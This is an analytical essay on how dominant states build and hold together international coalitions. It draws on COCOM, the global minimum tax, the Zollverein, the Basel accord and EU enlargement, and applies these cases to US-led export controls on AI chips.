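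Limao and Saggi find that a bond can solve the enforcement problem. Each country deposits money before trade begins and loses it if it breaks the agreement, so the small countries no longer have to threaten anything. A fine alone does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to make the large country pay it. If the small countries are too poor to post bonds, the large country's bond combined with fines still helps. If the large country cannot post one either, nothing improves. The model assumes that a country fails to post a bond only because it lacks the means, but a powerful state may simply refuse.

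Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies had the better bargaining position, whereas Limao and Saggi think that small trading partners have the worse one. Both can be right, because a dominant member gets its way more easily when it can withhold the good from one state at a time. The United States could not deter an attack on West Germany without also protecting Belgium, which lies behind it, but it can close its market to Antigua alone.

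### Why a leader might bind itself

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the most powerful states have often gained by giving up some of this freedom. He compares the settlements the victors made after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that has just won a great war knows its lead will shrink, and weaker states fear it will dominate or abandon them. If it accepts rules that limit what it can do, they have less reason to resist, and the rules may still favour it after its power has declined.

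Suppose that a leader can extract 10 a year for the next ten years, but only 2 a year in the twenty years after that, when the others have caught up. That adds up to 140. If it settles for rules that give it 7 a year throughout, it gets 210. (These figures are invented, and a leader that cares much less about the distant future would choose differently.)

Commitment is again the difficulty, because the others will accept such a bargain only if the leader cannot easily drop the rules when they become inconvenient. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this commitment credible, because allies can follow their debates and lobby their officials, and because institutions become harder to undo as firms and governments adapt to them. His critic Randall Schweller replied that institutions rarely stop a dominant state from doing what it really wants. In 1971, for instance, the United States stopped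 exchanging dollars for gold without consulting its partners. This ended a central promise of the monetary system it had built in 1944. But NATO has kept American forces in Europe for more than seventy years.

### COCOM

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) tested this kind of self-restraint. The United States began restricting exports to the Soviet bloc in 1948, but Western European firms made many of the same goods. In November 1949 the United States agreed with Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries to coordinate their controls, and COCOM started work in Paris in January 1950. By 1953 it included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s.

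COCOM had no founding treaty, and its members kept its work secret, partly because the French and Italian governments faced large Communist parties at home. In its early years the members kept three lists of industrial goods. They would not sell goods on the first list to the Soviet bloc, would sell only limited quantities of those on the second, and would report sales of those on the third to one another. Arms and nuclear materials had separate lists. Each government issued its own licences and prosecuted its own firms.

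Decisions had to be unanimous. If a French company wanted to sell a listed machine to Poland, France asked the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse. The United States could therefore veto its allies' exports of listed goods, but any member, even Luxembourg, could veto an addition to the lists.

Outside the committee, the members were far from equal. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan. The law behind the plan required American officials to withhold supplies that a recipient would use to make goods for the East if the United States would not license those exports itself. The Battle Act of October 1951 went further, requiring the president to end military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly allowed listed goods to reach the Soviet bloc. He could make an exception for goods other than arms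 and nuclear materials if ending the aid would harm American security. The United States could therefore use the same aid to pay countries for cooperating and to penalise them for allowing such sales.

No COCOM member ever lost its aid under the Battle Act. Aid to Denmark continued even after a Danish shipyard delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union in 1952. This can mean that the threat worked so well that the United States hardly needed to carry it out, or that nobody took it seriously. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson gives the threat a large role in his 1968 history, while Michael Mastanduno gives it a small one in *Economic Containment* (1992). Mastanduno argues that the allies accepted a broad embargo mainly because the Korean War alarmed them, and that American officials were unwilling to risk the alliance for the embargo.

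Later events support Mastanduno. After the Korean War ended in July 1953, Britain pressed for shorter lists, and in August 1954 the members cut them by roughly half, although the United States preferred to keep more. COCOM had also applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain announced that it would drop the stricter rules for China, and most other members followed. The Battle Act was still in force in both years but prevented neither change.

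Mastanduno distinguishes a strategic embargo, which covers only goods of direct military use, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken the rival's whole economy. COCOM's members often confused the two. The allies would generally support a strategic embargo, but they accepted economic warfare only during the Korean War years. The United States kept longer lists of its own, so its firms lost sales that European competitors could pick up. In his view, COCOM worked best when the United States asked for a short list and kept to it.

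In the 1970s the United States often did neither. As relations with the Soviet Union improved, it became the member that requested the most exceptions. It also delayed or questioned other members' requests, which led some allies to suspect it of protecting American companies rather than Western security. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States stopped agreeing to exceptions for the Soviet Union, but its allies did not want the much wider embargo it sought.

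The worst dispute took place outside COCOM's rules. Western European companies had agreed to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Europe. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies using American technology under licence, from delivering the equipment. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their firms to honour their contracts, and some did. The administration lifted the ban in November. The United States uses similar leverage over foreign firms in its current controls on AI chips.

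COCOM then recovered for a few years, as the members agreed on new controls for computers and met more often, but they still could not see everything their firms sold. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the controllers. After the sale became public in 1987, Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, and Japan tightened its laws. Congress could impose this penalty on one company more easily than it could cut off all aid to an ally.

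The United States also tried to bring in countries outside COCOM. A 1985 change to its export law let it offer countries that adopted comparable controls the same easy access to American technology that COCOM members had. Neutral countries such as Austria and Switzerland tightened their rules, and the prospect of losing American technology gave them another reason to do so.

COCOM lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Its members shortened the lists sharply in 1990 and 1991 and dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia as a member. Members still agree on common lists by consensus, but none can veto another's sale. The old veto had depended on a shared enemy, which a group that included Russia did not have.

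It is hard to say how much the embargo slowed the Soviet Union, since Soviet agents stole or secretly bought a good deal of Western technology. But COCOM lasted 44 years as a coalition. The American veto lasted that long partly because the lists covered goods that most allies would not have wanted to sell anyway.

### A leader that exempts itself

In the global minimum tax, the dominant member helped design common rules and then obtained an exemption from the parts it disliked. In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed that multinational companies with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax wherever they operate, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. The aim was to stop countries from competing for companies by cutting taxes.

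The agreement allows three kinds of top-up tax. Suppose a company based in one country earns 100 million in another, which taxes it at 5 per cent. The shortfall is 10 million, ignoring a deduction for local staff and equipment. The low-tax country can collect the 10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the company's home country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If neither does, other countries where the company operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

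The design resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power. Once enough countries have adopted these rules, a low-tax country can no longer offer large companies a 5 per cent rate, because other countries will collect the difference up to 15 per cent. The low-tax country may as well collect that tax itself. The undertaxed profits rule also put pressure on the United States, because other countries could tax the shortfall if research or investment credits reduced an American company's tax at home to less than 15 per cent.

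The Biden administration had supported the agreement, but Congress never passed the laws needed to implement it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then put a "revenge tax", section 899, into a draft of their tax bill. It would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair. On 28 June 2025 the other G7 members accepted the principle that American-owned groups should be fully exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, for their domestic and foreign profits. In return the Treasury got Congress to drop the tax, as Transport Topics reported. The G7 (2025) called removing the tax "crucial" to the understanding.

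The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions approved this "side-by-side" arrangement on 5 January 2026. The OECD's announcement, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, presents it as a way to preserve the gains of the minimum tax. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* calls it a "historic victory in preserving U.S. sovereignty".

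The exemption is formally open to any country that already taxed its companies' domestic and foreign income heavily enough before 2026 and gives them credit for other countries' domestic top-up taxes. But when the deal was published, only the United States was on the list of qualifying countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026).

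American companies still face a minimum tax on foreign income, but it is looser. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, put the rate at about 14 per cent from January 2026. The United States also averages a company's foreign taxes across countries. If an American company earns 100 million in a country with no corporate tax and 100 million in one that taxes it at 28 per cent, its average is 14 per cent and it may owe nothing more. A similar European company would owe about 15 million on the untaxed profit. Armitage and Perez note that this may encourage companies to locate in the United States.

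The other countries kept the domestic top-up tax. Ireland, for example, can still charge an American company 15 per cent on what it earns in Ireland. A low-tax country cannot easily attract American companies by exempting them, because a top-up tax with such an exemption risks losing its recognised status (KPMG, 2026). The United States got its companies exempted from the rules that let foreign governments tax profits earned elsewhere, but each government can still choose to collect the 15 per cent minimum on profits earned in its own country.

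One reason the agreement did not collapse is that a country that collects its own top-up tax gains revenue even if the United States stays out. By August 2026 more than 60 countries had introduced the minimum tax, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026). A limit on a dangerous technology might not survive exempting its dominant member, because the other members would get no revenue for their restraint and the exempt state could be the main source of danger.

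EY (2026) reports that countries that had already adopted the minimum tax have promised to put the exemption into their own laws for financial years from 1 January 2026. Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026) describes Ireland doing so in November 2026. In September the participating countries published a framework for reviewing one another's laws, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework For Legislative Reviews* (2026), and they promised further guidance on discriminatory taxes by the end of the year. They also plan to finish reviewing the whole arrangement by 2029.

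The exemption also restricts the United States, because it depends on American tax law staying strict enough to qualify. A future Congress that cut the minimum tax might expose American companies to foreign top-up taxes again. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *US’ Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty* (2026) objects to the deal for this reason. But the strength of the restriction depends on other countries' willingness to withdraw the exemption, and in 2025 they gave way when Congress threatened to tax them.

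## Bringing rules into line step by step

The global minimum tax began with a wide membership and a single rate, and its largest member later obtained an exemption. A coalition can also begin with strict rules and few members, then admit other states when they are ready. Whether it should depends on whether strict rules, which political scientists call "depth", conflict with wide membership, which they call "breadth".

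### Depth against breadth

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue for starting small. In their model, the members vote on one rule that applies to them all. Suppose that eleven states share a lake, and that without an agreement the cleanest would put 1 unit of pollution into it, the next 2, and so on up to 11. If all eleven choose a common limit by simple majority, the middle state decides and the limit is 6. If only the five cleanest states vote, the limit is 3. (The units are invented.)

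The stricter five-state agreement reduces the lake's pollution less than the eleven-state agreement would. States already below the limit change nothing, so the five-state agreement lowers total pollution from 66 units to 63. The eleven-state agreement would lower it to 51, if the dirtiest states were willing to sign. But if the other six states later joined the five at a limit of 3, the total would fall to 30. The case for starting small therefore depends on admitting the others later without loosening the limit much.

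Requiring a large majority to change the rules helps with this. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume a two-thirds majority, which is eight votes out of eleven. If the six dirtier states all joined at a limit of 3, eight members would vote to loosen it to 4, but only seven would want to loosen it further. At a limit of 8, only seven would want to tighten it. The same eleven states could therefore settle at 4 or at 8, depending on the starting limit.

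Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments to the assumption that every member follows the same rule. If each state can have its own pollution limit, admitting a dirty state gives the clean ones no reason to pollute more. The dirty state wants a high limit for itself and gains nothing if its neighbours have one too.

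In his model, one state proposes a limit for each of the others, and they accept or reject it. One of his examples has four clean states and one dirty state:

| | Proposer (clean) | Each of the other three clean states | Dirty state | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| The four clean states agree | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| All five agree | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

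Admitting the dirty state leads the three other clean states to accept stricter rules. They benefit from the dirty state's cut, so the proposer can ask more of them before they would rather reject the proposal.

The argument is weakest in explaining why the dirty state signs, since that state would be better off outside a four-state agreement than inside the five-state one. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that a single refusal prevents any agreement, which he acknowledges as a limitation. Giving states different obligations can remove the conflict between depth and breadth, but a state that can free-ride still needs a payment or a penalty to join. Differentiated obligations also take longer to negotiate, as in Verdier's account of the nuclear deals.

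Sometimes a single rule is unavoidable. A monetary union has one money supply and a customs union has one external tariff. When the European Community adopted its common tariff, some members had to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated. An agreement on frontier AI could set different compute limits for different states, but a shared method of testing models has to be the same for everyone.

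The evidence suggests that some kinds of strict terms deter states from joining an agreement and others do not. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, compared more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that specific obligations deterred states, monitoring and enforcement did not, and offers of assistance attracted members. In trade, Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect a trade-off between depth and participation when a group of states first negotiates, but not in its later agreements. Starting with few members may also help an agreement last. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which narrow and deep agreements outlast broad and shallow ones, and a small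 coalition can grow large over time.

### The Zollverein

The Zollverein could have only one external tariff. Prussia set it first and recruited members afterwards. In 1818 Prussia abolished its internal duties and began to charge moderate ones at its outer border, aiming for about 10 per cent. Hesse-Darmstadt adopted this system in 1828 and Hesse-Cassel in 1831. Bavaria and Württemberg, which had a customs union of their own, agreed in March 1833 to merge it with Prussia's. Saxony and the small Thuringian states also joined, and the Zollverein came into force on 1 January 1834. Hanover did not join until 1854.

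The founding treaty of the German Confederation provided for joint talks on trade, but Prussia negotiated with one state at a time. Ploeckl (2010) explains this choice in *The Zollverein and the Formation of a Customs Union*. Each time a state joined the customs union, those still outside lost transit trade, customs revenue and bargaining power with foreign countries, so they would accept worse terms than before.

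Suppose that states A and B each have 10 if nobody joins Prussia. If A joins, B is left with 6, and if B joins, A is left with 9. In joint talks, one refusal ends everything, so Prussia must offer each of them 10, or 20 in total. If it signs up A for 10 first, it can then get B for 6, which makes 16. Starting with B would cost it 19. Prussia should therefore begin with the state whose entry does the others the most harm. (The rule is Ploeckl's, but the numbers are invented.)

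Hesse-Darmstadt fits this rule well. It had no major trade route, did not connect Prussia's eastern and western territories, and cost Prussia money. Hesse-Darmstadt's government estimated its gain at 280,000 gulden a year, almost 5 per cent of its budget. But its accession put pressure on the small states around it and blocked the expansion of the southern union. Most of the remaining states responded within months by forming a rival trade league. Prussia refused to negotiate with the league as a whole, and Hesse-Cassel, which lay between the two parts of Prussia, broke away three years later.

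Gruber saw the same go-it-alone power in Mexico's decision to seek a trade deal, but Prussia's power was limited. Naked Capitalism's *How Britain Unified Germany* points out that Dutch control of the mouth of the Rhine weakened Prussia's bargaining position in the late 1820s.

The economic historian Rolf Dumke argues instead that states joined to save money. A small state has a long border for its area, so guarding it could cost as much as the duties brought in. Bavaria's customs costs rose from about 25 per cent of revenue to more than 40 per cent after it began to guard the border of a small detached territory. In the Zollverein, members paid for a single outer border and divided the remaining revenue by population. Ploeckl objects that these savings do not explain the order in which states joined. The two accounts are compatible, since a common border can create a surplus while the order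 of joining determines who gets it.

Zollverein members had to agree unanimously on any tariff change. Prussia limited the number of vetoes by offering full membership only to larger states, while small enclaves gave up control of their tariffs in return for a share of the revenue. Prussia could also threaten to end the union, because the treaties ran for fixed periods. In 1862 it signed a low-tariff treaty with France, which several southern members rejected. Prussia announced that it would not renew the union with them after 1865, and they accepted the treaty.

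### The Basel accord

Two dominant members launched the Basel accord of 1988. It set a minimum for bank capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. More capital makes a bank safer but its lending less profitable. After the loan losses of the 1980s, American regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, but American banks feared that competitors with less, especially Japanese ones, would take their business.

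In January 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on a common definition of capital and on weighting each asset by its risk. Under the final accord, a bank needed capital equal to 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. It needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a company, $4 million for the same amount of home mortgages, and none for a rich country's government bonds.

According to *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001), Japan, Germany and France accepted this framework with minor changes, partly because they worried that their banks might not meet the standards of New York and London. Japan won one useful concession, which let its banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The central bankers of the large industrial countries adopted the guidelines in December 1987 and gave banks until the end of 1992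 to comply.

The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), interpret the accord as a transfer of wealth from foreign banks to American ones. In their account, Congress wanted to satisfy voters who resented help for banks after the Latin American debt crisis, without putting American banks at a disadvantage abroad. It could do both if foreign competitors had to bear the same cost. Japan agreed because it was threatened with exclusion from the American and British markets.

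This is a plausible account of the motive, but the transfer may not have taken place. John Wagster found in 1996 that Japanese bank shares had gained almost a third in value around the announcements of the accord, while bank shares in other countries had not. Tokyo share prices were booming at the time, which made the concession Japan had won valuable. After share prices collapsed in 1990, Japanese banks lost much of the capital they had been counting.

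### When followers copy and when they evade

Simmons explains how such a rule spreads by asking whether other countries gain from copying the dominant regulator, and whether it suffers if they do not:

| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by evading |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader suffers if they differ** | Bank capital: market pressure spreads the rule, with technical help from an international body | Money laundering: the leader applies political pressure, often through an international body |
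| **The leader hardly suffers** | Company accounts: firms adopt American rules to list their shares in New York | Harmonisation is unlikely |

Bank capital rules spread easily because a bank from a country with lax rules looks risky to other banks. By 1994 all 129 countries in a survey had capital requirements, and 92 per cent reported an approach like Basel's. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds a similar motive in poorer countries, where large banks and regulators adopt international standards to improve their reputation with foreign investors.

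As more countries tighten their rules against money laundering, the remaining havens can charge more for secrecy, which gives them more reason to hold out. In 1988 Congress authorised the president to cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American payments system, but the law achieved little, partly because the Treasury opposed it and American banks feared retaliation. The United States then turned to the Financial Action Task Force, which rich countries created in 1989 to review one another's laws and press outsiders to change theirs. Turkey did not make money laundering a crime until the task force had sanctioned the country.

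A safety test that customers trusted would probably spread like bank capital rules, because untested AI models would be harder to sell. A limit on compute is more like anti-money-laundering rules, because each country that obeys it makes developing AI elsewhere more profitable.

Even when countries adopt a rule readily, compliance may be mainly on paper. The Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan reported a capital ratio above 10 per cent in March 1998, but it had not recognised many of its bad loans, and the government had to nationalise it that October. Andrew Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008) calls this "mock compliance" and finds it in Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis. In his account, governments adopted the international standards but let banks evade them where compliance was expensive and outsiders could not easily check. Simmons reports that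 bringing Indonesia's banks up to the 8 per cent ratio would have cost nearly 15 per cent of a year's output. Market pressure rewards a high published ratio because investors can see the ratio but not the quality of the loans behind it.

The same difficulty affects research on depth and breadth. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* separates what trade agreements require from how much they increase trade, because the two can differ greatly.

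### Joining the European Union

The European Union (EU) requires much more of its members than a capital ratio. Majone (2014) notes in *Policy Harmonization* that the Treaty of Rome made harmonisation one of three legal techniques for building the common market. A country that joins today must adopt all the law that has accumulated since.

Negotiators divide this law into chapters on subjects such as competition, the environment and the courts. There were 31 chapters for the ten countries that joined in 2004, and there are 35 now. The talks are mostly about when the candidate will apply each rule, not whether it will. The EU sets benchmarks that the candidate must meet before it can open or close certain chapters, and any member can block a step. Since 2020, the EU has opened the chapters on courts, corruption and basic rights first and closed them last, because a country with weak courts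 cannot reliably enforce the rules in the other chapters.

Transition periods postpone some rules until after entry. The Montreal Protocol's grace period helped only developing countries, but the EU's transition periods protected existing members as well as new ones. From 2004, existing members could restrict workers from eight of the new members for up to seven years. Farmers in the new member countries at first received only 25 per cent of the normal direct payments, and the payments did not reach 100 per cent until 2013. In return, Poland could restrict foreigners' purchases of farmland for 12 years. Some steps take much longer, and Bulgaria, which joined the EU in 2007, adopted the euro only in January 2026.

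The EU also pays candidates to reform. For 2024–2027 it offered the Western Balkans up to €6 billion, a third of it in grants and the rest in cheap loans. It releases the money in instalments as governments complete agreed reforms.

In 2004 and 2005, Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier studied when the EU's conditions had changed policy in central and eastern Europe. They used case studies of different countries and policies to compare three explanations for why governments adopted EU rules. Governments may have wanted membership, come to regard the rules as right, or found that the rules solved a problem at home. The desire for membership fitted the cases best. Adoption was patchy until membership became a realistic prospect, then spread to almost every area, including those where the rules were burdensome.

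The main exceptions were conditions that threatened a government's hold on power. Slovakia's prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, ignored the EU's complaints about his treatment of the opposition, and in 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group invited to negotiate membership. Slovakia changed its policies only after he lost power in 1998. Conditions worked there because voters and opposition parties could replace the government, which may not be possible elsewhere.

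The offer also has to be credible, which means that compliance must improve a country's chances of joining. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a government values membership at 100 and puts the burden of reform at 20. If reform raises its chance of joining from 10 to 80 per cent, the expected gain is 70, which is more than the burden, so it should reform. If other members may block it anyway, so that reform raises its chance only to 25 per cent, the expected gain is 15 and it should not. North Macedonia changed its name to end a dispute with Greece, but France blocked accession talks in 2019 and Bulgaria did so in 2020. Other candidates could conclude that even a painful concession might bring them nothing.

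### Backsliding and staged membership

Once a country has joined, the EU can no longer withhold membership. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary weakened the courts and independent media after 2010, and Poland's government took control of much of its judiciary after 2015. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other governments have found a serious breach, and Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other from such a finding.

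Withholding money is easier, because it does not require unanimity. In December 2022 the EU froze about €6.3 billion intended for Hungary. A year later, citing court reforms, it released €10.2 billion from a separate set of blocked funds. The release came the day before a summit at which Hungary could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine. The European Commission denied any connection, but critics did not believe it. The timing shows how a member's veto can weaken the penalties against that member.

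Most new members kept the rules they had adopted. Sedelmeier found that in their first years, the countries that joined in 2004 had a better record than older members of writing EU law into national law. Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib studied employment law in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia, and found that much of it went unenforced because courts and labour inspectorates were weak. They called this a "world of dead letters", and placed Ireland and Italy in it too. Among old members as well as new ones, adopting a law was therefore no guarantee that it would be applied.

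Recent proposals would grant membership in stages, so that the EU still has rights and benefits to withhold. In 2021 researchers in Brussels and Belgrade proposed that candidates should receive more money and take part in more meetings as their ratings improved, and that new members should at first have no veto. In October 2025 Politico reported that EU officials were considering a similar limit on new members' voting rights. The next month the Commission called for future accession treaties to include stronger safeguards against backsliding. Early in 2026 officials discussed "reverse enlargement", under which Ukraine would join first and earn the rights and benefits of membership later.

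Admitting a country before it reforms gives up the incentive that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found most effective, so later benefits would have to be large enough to replace it. Candidates also fear that a temporary second-class status could become permanent, since existing members would have to agree to end it. Giving candidates smaller benefits before they join avoids both problems. For example, Ukraine and Moldova joined the EU's free mobile roaming area in January 2026, long before they could expect to become members.

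### A procedure for harmonising in stages

The first common rule should be one that the founders already apply and outsiders can copy. Prussia used its own tariff, and the United States and Britain used a standard that their regulators wanted anyway. But if a coalition chooses its first rule only because it is easy, it can adopt many more before discovering that a member cannot enforce any of the others. The EU's decision to begin with the courts reduces that risk.

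Prussia's way of choosing the next member works only if states lose more by staying out as others join. A limit on pollution or compute does not have this effect by itself, so the coalition has to add a benefit that only members get, such as the American exemptions for allies with matching chip controls.

A state should move to the next step once it applies the rules in practice, rather than when it passes them into law. A supervisor can examine a sample of a bank's loans instead of accepting its published ratio, or count labour inspections instead of labour laws. Checking practice takes longer and gives existing members more opportunities to invent objections. Published benchmarks can limit those objections, but only if members agree not to add new benchmarks after the candidate has met the original ones.

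The coalition should be able to withdraw part of a state's reward after it has joined. If obeying the rules costs a government 8 a year, it will stop once its benefits are secure, however valuable they are. It will keep obeying if breaking the rules would certainly lose it a benefit of 10 a year. But if there is only a 50 per cent chance that the others will notice and act, the benefit at risk must be worth more than 16 a year. The decision to withdraw the benefit should also not depend on the offender or its allies. Money, market access and future chip deliveries can meet these conditions, but knowledge that a state has already received cannot.

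## The AI coalitions the United States leads today

Chip deliveries are already the main thing the United States offers and withholds in its AI coalitions. It can do this because American companies design most AI chips and most of the data centres that run them are in the United States. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the American share of the power capacity of AI data centres at 67 per cent in 2024. It projects a share of 73 per cent in 2030, compared with about 5 per cent for China and 3 per cent for Britain.

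The United States has a large lead over China in AI computing on every measure, though estimates of China's share vary. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in May 2025 that China had 15 per cent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and the United States about three-quarters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11 per cent of power capacity, based on Epoch's data about who owns the chips. These figures measure different things. Chips that a Chinese company owns in Malaysia count as Chinese in a list of owners and as Malaysian in a list of locations. Foreign researchers probably also miss some data centres in China.

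### Suppliers that few can replace

The United States cannot make these chips alone. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Other steps depend on a few companies in the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan:

| Input | Main suppliers | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML (Netherlands) | None for the most advanced machines, Nikon (Japan) for some older types |
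| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States), on a smaller scale |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Micron (United States) |
| Light-sensitive coatings and silicon wafers | Several Japanese companies | Smaller or less advanced suppliers elsewhere |

None of these four is a great military power, yet each could hold up the production of new AI chips. In the earlier example of one large state and three small ones, a small state that left took away part of the others' benefit, whereas a state with an irreplaceable supplier can take away all of it. If a year's output of chips is worth 100 and needs all four inputs, each supplier can correctly say that the whole 100 depends on it, but nobody could pay each of them 100.

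This veto is limited because it doesn't affect chips already in data centres and because the suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and TSMC's factories use a lot of American equipment. All four suppliers also rely on American troops or weapons for their defence. A supplier that cut off the United States would therefore risk much more than its sales. Declining to join an American restriction is a safer way to use the veto.

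Using a veto also encourages customers to find a way around it. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean chipmakers kept working, bought more from other suppliers and helped domestic ones expand. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

The United States needs fewer partners to keep a chipmaking machine from China than to build a chip. If only one company makes the machine, as with ASML's most advanced models, one government can stop the sale. But much of the other equipment in a chip factory has competing suppliers in different countries, such as the American company Applied Materials and Japan's Tokyo Electron. If companies in three countries each sold China 4 units of similar equipment and one country stopped its sales, the other two could sell 6 each. The first country would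 lose its sales, and China would still get all 12 units.

### How the allies adopted chip controls

The first Trump administration needed only the Netherlands' cooperation to stop China from getting ASML's most advanced machine, which prints chips with extreme ultraviolet light. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, recounts that the machine contained too little American technology for the United States to block the sale under its own law. American officials instead showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. The Dutch have kept these machines from China since 2019.

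In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced computing chips. The United States acted before its allies had agreed to follow, so American makers of chipmaking tools lost sales that Japanese and Dutch competitors could pick up.

The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect in July, and Dutch controls on ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines, one step below the most advanced type, followed in September. In October the United States added more equipment to its list. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls this an apparent attempt at parity with the Japanese and Dutch rules. The dominant member started the process but also adjusted its rules to those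 of its partners.

The United States did not openly pay Japan or the Netherlands for their lost sales, but it could offer to give up some of its claims over foreign-made goods. American export law covers a foreign product if it contains more than a certain share of American parts or, under the foreign direct product rule, if American technology or software went into making it. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so the United States can apply this rule to chips that never pass through its territory.

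According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the Bureau added two more such rules in December 2024, one of them for chipmaking equipment. It also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, which mainly affected the two South Korean producers. The equipment rule exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

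The exemption rewards an ally for harmonising its rules, and the United States gives up almost nothing by granting it. Amuse on X reports that in September 2024 the licensing of two ASML machines moved from Washington to The Hague because the Dutch had updated their controls. This gave the Dutch government the power to decide but did not necessarily increase ASML's sales, so such an exemption is worth more to a government that cares about its sovereignty than to the company that bears the loss.

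Adopting the controls in stages also gave China time to stock up on equipment. Chinese companies accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). By one estimate it cites, Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep ultraviolet machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The EU's transition periods gave its members time to adjust without weakening the final rule, but when a rule is meant to deny something to an outsider, the outsider can also use the transition to prepare.

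China has still fallen far behind in making AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. Some chips do get past the controls, however. Epoch also found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia, and in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of its chips had ended up in China.

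The United States has not always kept to the restraint it asks of others. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, around the end of 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an AI chip one generation behind the newest, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia has since stopped those sales. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) reports that the Dutch politician Bart Groothuis complained of a double standard, because the United States wanted to stop European sales of chipmaking machines to China while letting some American companies sell China the chips themselves.

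### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide rules for access to advanced American chips. Its Framework for AI Diffusion sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies got almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes got none. The rest could import chips up to a national limit. This middle group included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

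A company from the middle group could avoid the national limit by meeting American security conditions for its data centres. One approved company could then get more than six times as much compute as the limit allowed its whole country. Companies without approval had to compete for the national allocation, so each had a reason to apply before the others used it up. The framework thus offered chips as a side payment for harmonisation. It also restricted exports of the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers a model learns in training and all that anyone needs to run a copy.

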